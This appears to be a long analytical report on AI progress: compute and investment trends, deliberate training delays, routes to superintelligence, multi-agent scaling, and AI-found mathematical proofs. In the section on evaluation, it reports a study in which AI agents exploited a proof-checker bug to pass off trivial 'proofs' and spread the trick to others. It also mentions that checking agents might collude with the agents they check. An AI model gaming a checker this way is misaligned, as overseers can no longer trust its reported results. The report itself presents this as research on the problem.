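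METR's later results imply a gain of roughly 3 percent per point, which makes Naam's figure look less extreme. Naam's September argument that there were no signs of acceleration has become harder to defend since METR's report and the November models. The claim about the loop could still hold, because research can speed up without sustaining its own acceleration. Naam expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

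### Money, chips and power

For now, companies are buying chips at an enormous rate. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases, some lasting up to 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for equipment, energy and other purchases. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total includes some items unrelated to data centres, such as content licences.

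Five technology companies may spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This spending has pushed free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, below zero at Alphabet and Meta, and Oracle expects its own to stay negative until 2028. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) finds that the five largest companies can no longer cover their spending with money from their operations, and that the gap is widening. Further growth in spending therefore depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

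Investors' worries about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies in late October. On 5 November the broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent in a day, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Lower share prices can make new data centres harder to finance, though they don't stop work on those already half built.

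Memory chips are already scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the world's memory capacity, as Android Authority reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI companies have outbid phone and computer makers, but they can't keep doubling their share of the supply, so further growth will need new factories.

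Local opposition could also slow the construction of data centres. On 3 November, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Companies can often build somewhere else, so the votes are more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to stop it altogether. They would have a larger effect if state governments also restricted data centres.

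### How long compute can keep growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. This pace looks fairly secure for another year. OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if it reaches 12 gigawatts, its power use will have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and newer chips do more computation per unit of power. In June, Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a little more than threefold a year.

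However, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the AI industry as a whole, and they can't increase their share of its chips forever. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest up to about $740 billion this year, 80 percent more than the roughly $410 billion they invested in 2025. Three more years of growth at that rate would raise the five-company total from $828 billion to about $4.8 trillion in 2029, close to Germany's annual output. AI revenue would have to grow very quickly to justify that spending.

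Developers have lengthened their largest training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but runs of more than nine months make little economic sense because newer chips and methods overtake them. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach that length in about 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies bought chips even faster.

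Larger sites also take longer to build. A 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, was due to take two years, whereas Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years, according to Epoch AI. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Companies therefore have to commit more money further in advance to models whose revenue they can't yet predict.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that investment, chips, data and power could all keep growing on trend until 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029, with fivefold annual growth falling to roughly 1.5- to 1.7-fold. In that case, another advance as large as the one since ChatGPT would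 take 20 to 25 years instead of about six.

Compute can probably keep growing at close to its recent pace through 2027, and perhaps until 2030 if investors keep paying. Sustaining this pace for much longer would require AI to contribute substantially to the economy first.

### Slowing down on purpose

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No safety incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

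The AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer pause, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect can be much shorter than the delay because research continues in the meantime, so the training run can use better methods than it would have used in November. The estimate is compatible with Amodei's description, since a company can lose much of its commercial lead in six weeks even if the date at which AI becomes dangerous barely changes.

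A waiting period could do more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law under which companies could not use a significantly better model to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Lifland gives median estimates of how far each policy would push back two milestones, assuming it applied throughout the acceleration:

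| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

All these figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain. But a waiting period should have more effect than a single delay, because it lengthens every cycle in which AI helps to build better AI, while postponing a training run lengthens only one.

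Amodei thinks stopping AI development completely is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. Lifland favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, the United States could not slow down for years on its own without losing its lead.

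### Which brakes would end the acceleration

A brake that lengthens every step by the same proportion slows progress, but each step can still be shorter than the one before. Progress stops accelerating only if later steps stop getting shorter. The table compares three brakes, starting from a favourable case in which r is 2 and the first doubling of AI efficiency takes 12 months.

| Doubling | No brake | Every step takes 50% longer | Three-month wait after every step | r falls to 1 |
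|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12.7 months | 11.5 months | 12 months |
| Third | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.2 months | 12 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| All five | 34 months | 51 months | 49 months | 60 months |

If Forethought is right about data problems, they would act much like the 50 percent handicap. A mandatory delay would have a similar effect at first, but eventually, like a minimum length for training runs, it would limit progress to very fast exponential growth instead of letting it keep accelerating.

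Scale-dependent gains could have the effect shown in the last column. If they halved r from 2 to 1, progress would continue at a constant percentage rate. If they halved it from 1.2 to 0.6, each doubling would take about 60 percent longer than the last. A shortage of compute for experiments would also end the acceleration if σ is below 1, but the maximum speed of progress might be anywhere from twice to hundreds of times today's.

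The effect of slower chip growth depends on r, the strength of the feedback loop. If r is above 1 and there is no ceiling, AI research would keep speeding up even if nobody built another data centre, but below 1, long-run progress depends on new chips. At an r of 0.6, the Jones equation implies about three doublings of algorithmic efficiency for every two doublings in the number of chips. If the number of chips doubled half as often, algorithms would eventually improve half as fast. Cunningham and colleagues and Naam both put r below 1 today, so a collapse in investment over the next few years could still end the present acceleration.

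## Would progress continue past human-level AI?

A shortage of chips or money could stop AI progress at any level of ability. Human level would be a natural stopping point only if something tied AI's ability to that of people. Training and evaluation might do so, because AI learns mostly from concepts that people have already formed and developers mostly judge it by comparing it with people. Either could slow progress beyond human level in some fields, but AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 make a general halt at that level look unlikely.

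### What computers add to a human-level mind

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence. An AI can take in several books in seconds. It can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once, if it has more computing power. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can move from one computer to another. Developers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. The copies can also share what they learn by averaging the numerical changes that each copy's experience would make to the network.

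All six advantages grow as computers improve. Faster computers help people too, but they help AI more, so the gap widens. AI also has disadvantages. Brains may use energy more efficiently than computers. Neil Lawrence, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, also argues that slow communication is useful to people. Because they can say so little at a time, they have to compress what they know into general ideas, which a machine that can take in and pass on everything may never need to do.

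Copying matters most to the question of a stall. Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of the first AGI, and no better model ever follows. The number of copies can still grow:

| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Copies after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.5× | about 3,400 |
| Chips and investment | 3.75× | about 53,000 |
| Chips, investment and software efficiency | 10× | 1 million |
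| Higher estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse | 25× | about 16 million |

If whatever stopped the models from improving also stopped software from becoming more efficient, only the first two rows would apply.

Suppose the rival team in the definition of superintelligence has 30,000 experts, who together do 300,000 years of work in their decade. To do the same amount of work in one year, a company would need 300,000 copies at human speed, or 10,000 copies that think 30 times as fast. Those numbers are feasible according to the table, but the calculation makes two large assumptions. It assumes that every copy is as good as an expert, although the first AGI would be only about average at some things. It also assumes that the work can be divided neatly among the copies.

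### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which developers could follow at the same time.

Scaling means larger models, more data and more compute. Extra compute does little on its own, because blind search is hopeless even in chess. Strong chess engines examine a tiny share of the possible games, using rules of thumb to choose which moves to consider. Current models also gain less and less from longer thinking and soon plateau. Scaling therefore works best when a model learns better rules of thumb from larger training runs.

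A new paradigm would replace today's basic approach of training a large network, mostly on human-made data, and then freezing it. Models still have trouble learning after training, handling very long tasks and planning reliably, but many researchers are trying to fix these problems within the current approach, so the fixes may not require a new one. A new paradigm, such as one based on hardware that works more like neurons, is nearly impossible to forecast. Its advantages might also appear only at large scale, in which case a company would have to spend heavily on an unproven idea.

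Groups of AI agents could work like a company or a market. Human organisations need layers of management because nobody can talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that even AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model.

The last route is recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of it to human evolution:

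- In the genetic form, AI writes better code and designs for the next AI.
- In the cultural form, AI produces tools, proofs and data that later models learn from. AlphaZero reached superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its design.
- In the cooperative form, specialisation saves effort, which the group invests in further specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while also having to farm or hunt for food.

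| Route | Main uncertainty | How it could help the other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | How much ability each increase in scale brings | More compute for groups of agents and for experiments |
| New paradigms | When they will come and what they will require | Less data, energy or compute needed everywhere |
| Groups of agents | How abilities emerge in a group | More research labour and more training data |
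| Recursive self-improvement | Whether it explodes, fizzles out or does something in between | Better methods and more efficient software |

Gains on different routes can multiply. If more chips let a company run twice as many agents and a better method makes each agent twice as productive, the company gets up to four times as much work done. But three of the four routes (scaling, groups of agents and recursive self-improvement) need a lot of computing power, so a long chip shortage would hold them all back at once.

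### Which tasks gain from more agents

If single models stalled at human level, further progress would depend heavily on groups of models working together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every combination the same instructions, tools and compute budget.

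| Task | Change in score from using a group | What a single agent's score of 30% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with a central coordinator | +80.8% | 54% |
| Web browsing, with agents that talk to one another directly | +9.2% | 33% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game, all kinds of group | −39% to −70% | 9–18% |

Agents can work on parts of the financial task separately, but each step of the planning task depends on the ones before it. A single agent remembers everything it has done, while agents in a group have to summarise their work for one another, which uses up part of the budget and loses details. Groups also did worse on tasks that required many different tools.

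Errors multiplied 17.2-fold on the way to the final answer when agents worked independently and nobody compared their results, but 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work.

Groups tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks, so the benefit of a group may shift to harder problems. These patterns are rules of thumb, since the statistical model behind them explains only 37 percent of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicted the best form of organisation for 87 percent of the combinations held back to test it.

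The experiment provides limited evidence about superintelligence because it gave each group of agents the same total compute as a single agent. Its results show when splitting a fixed budget is worthwhile, but the argument about AGI concerns a budget that may grow tenfold a year. A group that wastes half its compute on coordination could still achieve far more than a single agent with a thousandth of the group's compute.

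Adding agents can lower accuracy even when nobody is trying to save compute. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured accuracy as groups of identical models grew. For two mid-sized models from 2024, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose to a peak and then fell sharply, while accuracy on tasks that mainly require knowledge held up better in larger groups. Small models did not benefit from being grouped, and their accuracy fell as the group grew. Together with the 45 percent threshold, this suggests that groups help most when the model is good enough to cooperate but the task is still too hard for it alone.

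Some of the benefit of using many agents may come from good organisation rather than from their number. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) shows that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to a group's performance while generating much less text. The method breaks down when the library has too many easily confused skills, though sorting them into a hierarchy helps.

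*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) argues that more agents add speed more than intelligence. Gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Suppose, for example, that one agent has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer. A hundred agents then have a 63 percent chance of solving it, and a thousand are almost certain to. But if the solution needs an idea that no copy of the model can have, a million copies do no better than one. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same places, so the real gain is usually smaller than in this calculation.

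Naam accepts that the data are thin, and none of these experiments came near a million agents. Human organisations benefit from having members who know different things, while today's agent groups benefit mostly from working in parallel, because their "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether groups of near-identical agents can gain much from cooperating. Developers could train real specialists and copy them as needed, which might remove part of the limit Naam describes.

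### Can AI form concepts that people don't have?

One argument for a ceiling near human level comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), he argues that computation does not occur in nature by itself. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they count as symbols only because someone has divided them into a finite set of meaningful states. According to Lerchner, only an agent with experiences can do this. The paper concludes that running a program can never make an AI conscious. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that Lerchner does not present this as his employer's view.

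Genewein and colleagues apply the argument about consciousness to discovery and call the resulting limit the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from text in which people have already organized the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models can combine these concepts very well, but they may be unable to extract new ones from raw observations. If so, their scores would rise quickly up to the edge of human knowledge and then much more slowly.

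The extension is weaker than it may seem. Even if Lerchner is right that computers have no experiences, a system without them might still sort raw data into categories that make better predictions. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample. It learned to judge positions without studying any human games, but people gave it the rules and the board.

Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but people took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and ran experiments along the way. If a single model failed to do the same by reasoning alone, we would learn little about how its limits compare with ours.

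Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a fairer version. In 2025 he asked whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, and said that AI clearly couldn't at the time. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports a version in which the AI would learn only from what people knew in 1911. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The AI would still have to combine these into a theory in which matter bends space and time, which took Einstein until 1915.

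Passing the test would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, provided no later physics had leaked into the AI's training data. A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the AI might fail for lack of data. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find the theory, so the test is much stricter than the definition of AGI as the level of a median person. It fits Hassabis's own definition, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities.

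The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which help classify the discoveries of 2026. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, as AlphaGo did in 2016 with a move that surprised expert commentators. Transformative creativity produces a new way of thinking, such as quantum theory. Genewein and colleagues place most of AI's achievements so far in the first two kinds.

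That seems right for the best-known results of 2026, such as AI's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. People had posed the question and defined its terms. But the proof shows that an AI trained largely on human work can go beyond what human experts had managed with the same concepts. If the barrier exists, AI could still go well beyond human level before reaching it. The line between exploring and transforming is also blurry, since a long proof may need new ideas along the way.

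Even a real barrier might only slow progress. AI could learn new concepts from sensors and experiments instead of from text, but it would have to test them against the physical world. Experiments on chemical reactions and living organisms take time, so this part of progress would be limited to the speed of experimental science.

### Improving without a reliable test

Developers can improve an AI only if they can tell a better version from a worse one. Suppose human judges compare pairs of research plans and choose the better one 90 percent of the time. If a model trains on their choices, its plans should improve. Once the plans are so advanced that the judges do no better than chance, their choices no longer contain useful information. If the judges also prefer plans that merely sound impressive, training will make the plans sound more impressive and possibly make them worse.

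Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and consider a crisis that slows AI progress "a serious possibility". Their definition of superintelligence shows the difficulty, because nobody can assemble such a large team of experts each time a company wants to test a model. Without a practical test, people might not recognise a superintelligence, especially if they gave it only ordinary tasks.

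Flawed tests can also make AI systems better at the wrong things. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents heard about the trick and used it on problems they hadn't solved. If the developers had trained the next model on these "proofs", it would have learned to cheat.

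Some agents in the same study objected to the cheating without being told to. They pointed it out to the others, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. They had no way to punish the cheats or reach the experimenters. Paglieri and colleagues think the agents could have contained the problem if they had. AI could therefore be part of the solution, as long as the agents doing the checking don't start cooperating with the ones they check.

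Several tests still work above human level. In a game such as chess, two versions of an AI can play each other, and the winner is better no matter how strong both are. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no person could have found. AI can also write new test problems for other AI. But each of these tests measures a particular skill, and nobody knows how to combine them into a practical measure of general intelligence. Scientific progress would be a broader test, though results come slowly and may depend on luck.

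The discoveries of 2026 fit this pattern closely. Genewein and colleagues mention computer-checked proofs and a project in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, tested them and drafted repairs. In both cases, a program can do most of the checking. METR found that models are much weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Progress beyond human level is therefore likely to be uneven, with the largest leads in fields where wrong answers can be detected quickly.

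Progress in AI research is only partly easy to measure. A program can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but people may need years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. If AI could improve only what it can measure, it might make its own software far more efficient without getting much better at judging how to use it.

### How likely is a stall exactly at AGI?

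Genewein and colleagues think progress is more likely to level off before AGI, or to continue fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence, than to stop exactly at human level. They have low confidence in this judgement, and it leaves aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which they can't rule out and which could make the transition very fast.

Their main reason is that a single obstacle would probably not stop progress near human level. If the abstraction barrier held back individual models, companies could still run more copies, run them faster and organise them better. All of this would stop near human level only if several bottlenecks became hard limits at about the same point. A plateau before AGI is easier to imagine, because AI might lack a basic ability, such as the ability to keep learning, without which working in groups would not help it much either.

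The judgement seems reasonable for weak superintelligence, but the evidence on groups gives less support for anything stronger. More copies help least with tasks where each step depends on the last or where nobody can easily check the answer, and a superintelligence has to excel at nearly all tasks, including these. AI could therefore spend years in the wide gap between AGI and ASI, far ahead of people in mathematics and programming but closer to their level in planning and judgement.

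## Do gains in AI speed up other sciences?

Gains in AI already speed up mathematics, far more than most experts expected a year ago. The evidence is thinner in biology and medicine, and much of it comes from the early stages of research, before anyone has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI's own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow ones, so a model that is very good at speeding up training code can help to build a better model even if it is no use in a hospital.

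### How narrow capabilities can accelerate alone

In this model, better algorithms raise both kinds of capability, but each improvement may add less to broad capability than the one before. In the invented example below, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less time than the last, as it would with a strong feedback loop, but adds half as much to broad capability.

| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Time taken | Broad ability gained | Gain per month |
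|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 8 points | 0.67 |
| Second | 8.5 months | 4 points | 0.47 |
| Third | 6 months | 2 points | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 1 point | 0.24 |

AI research speeds up throughout, but broad ability grows more slowly with each step. Growth in broad ability would also speed up if the gain from each doubling shrank by a smaller percentage than the time each doubling takes.

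Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of data could cause such a split. Scaling up today's methods might let AI beat people at improving algorithms, since computers already outperform us at many well-defined optimisation problems. But it might not be enough for practical work that has produced little data to learn from.

They also call their clean division "a strong simplification". An acceleration in narrow capabilities would probably cover many tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and it might later extend to work that is harder to check. Faster AI progress should therefore show up first in mathematics, and success there is only weak evidence about medicine.

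### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, are divisible only by themselves and one. They become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is one million. Yates recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 and that mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years.

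In August 2026 the problem still looked out of reach. Claude had just made an advance on the distribution of primes, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

Alpöge's part was substantial. He supplied the starting point, a combination of two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude worked out how to apply it to the real problem, partly by using areas of number theory that Alpöge did not know well. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

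Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), that is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

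Even so, other people confirmed the proof within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of these checkers took under 28 minutes to verify the full proof.

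### Two results about the difficulty of computing

Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how much work certain calculations require. It compares two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, each way of picking one entry from every row and column gives a product. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

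A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 quintillion of these products. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists.

The new proofs show that Valiant was right for any method that uses only additions and multiplications. For an *n*-by-*n* grid, Anthropic's version puts the number of steps at no less than:

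2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c above 0

An exponent of 1 would make this an ordinary power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, but with 4/3 it eventually outgrows every such power. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with an exponent of 5/4. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n steps the best known method takes. The permanent may therefore be much harder to compute than anyone has proved.

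Claude did nearly all the work on Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal research model found the argument, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, while Anthropic's staff helped to improve the presentation. People had posed the question and built a research programme around it, Geometric Complexity Theory, which the proof bypasses. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof's main ingredients include diagonalisation, one of the field's oldest techniques, and a variant of an existing algebraic tool.

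An October result concerned two computing problems. In 3SUM, a program must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the obvious methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. In the shortest-paths problem, a program must find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Researchers had long assumed that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3, and they used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

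Both assumptions turned out to be false. Claude discovered the algorithm that refutes them, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplified and strengthened the result. Once AI had shown that faster algorithms were possible, people quickly found another one. Six weeks after the first paper, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, published a different and easier algorithm for 3SUM with whole numbers, which takes about five pages to explain.

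The practical gain from this large theoretical advance is tiny. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, and the new method's overheads could easily cancel the saving. In the autumn, AI also refuted an assumption about how long it takes to solve hard logic puzzles, again with little practical gain. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the one that working programs already use.

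### Why quick checking helped

A computer can usually check a formal proof much faster than anyone can find one. An AI system can therefore make many attempts and throw away the failures, and developers can train the next model on the successes.

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained solutions to 372 major open problems, but the AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given, Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026). OpenAI must therefore have tried more than 3,700 problems. If a specialist had needed a month to judge each attempt, judging them all would have taken about 300 years of work. Some of the 372 solutions came without proofs in Lean, which a computer can check, so people still had to read those. Fortnow wrote that if the solutions held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

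Progress on individual problems is now similarly fast. The time needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows as a power of *n*, and for decades people reduced the exponent by small fractions. The best value was 2.37117 in August 2026 and 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author, admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that such a proof was possible.

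Repeating this kind of work should soon become cheap, even if the models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a search that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years, which a single mathematician could afford.

AI can also help people check human-written proofs faster. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in it within hours, whereas a referee might have needed months.

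### Where mathematics remains slow

Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide still relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses without proving them, though Lean had already checked them. Work on shortening the proof has begun, and Alpöge expects it to become much simpler. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read even for experts, and expects that people will need time to turn them into something enlightening.

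This delay slows mathematics only to the extent that the next discovery depends on people, since an AI can build on a Lean proof that nobody understands. But besides proving results, mathematicians choose the questions, invent the definitions and explain why a result is true, and no program can quickly check whether they have done that well. The three results above all answered questions that people had asked, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can form concepts of its own.

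Some problems remain hard even when answers can be checked quickly. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. A computer can confirm that the solutions found by a search are independent. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

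That is fast by past standards, because the record rank had risen by only one between 2006 and 2024. But the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so AI has so far extended an old method without finding a new one. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

In December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow also told readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. That problem asks whether every question whose answers can be checked quickly also has answers that can be found quickly. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue, but it concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than real computers.

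Expert predictions have a poor record here, though. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from even filling in the details of a proof. In January 2026 Gasarch said another famous conjecture would take 10 to 20 years to prove, and AI proved it by that autumn. Aaronson won't guess whether P versus NP will be solved next week or next year.

### From "testable" to "quickly testable"

The optimistic reading of these results is that similar gains will follow in other fields. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who thinks the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky adds that a week before the proof, forecasters expected it in 2035.

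The argument is strong for AI research, where many experiments finish within hours or days. It is weaker for other sciences because it doesn't account for how long tests take and how much they cost. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks, for example, may take several years and thousands of patients. An AI system that succeeds once in ten attempts is very valuable when a test takes minutes. If every attempt needs a clinical trial, that success rate would be little improvement, because the drug industry already succeeds about that often.

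### Biology in databases and at the bench

Some biological research can also go quickly, especially when it uses existing data. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years.

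Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed how new the finding was. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

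The dispute matters for measuring the speed-up even if Claude worked independently, because a discovery that another team has already made advances science less than one nobody was close to.

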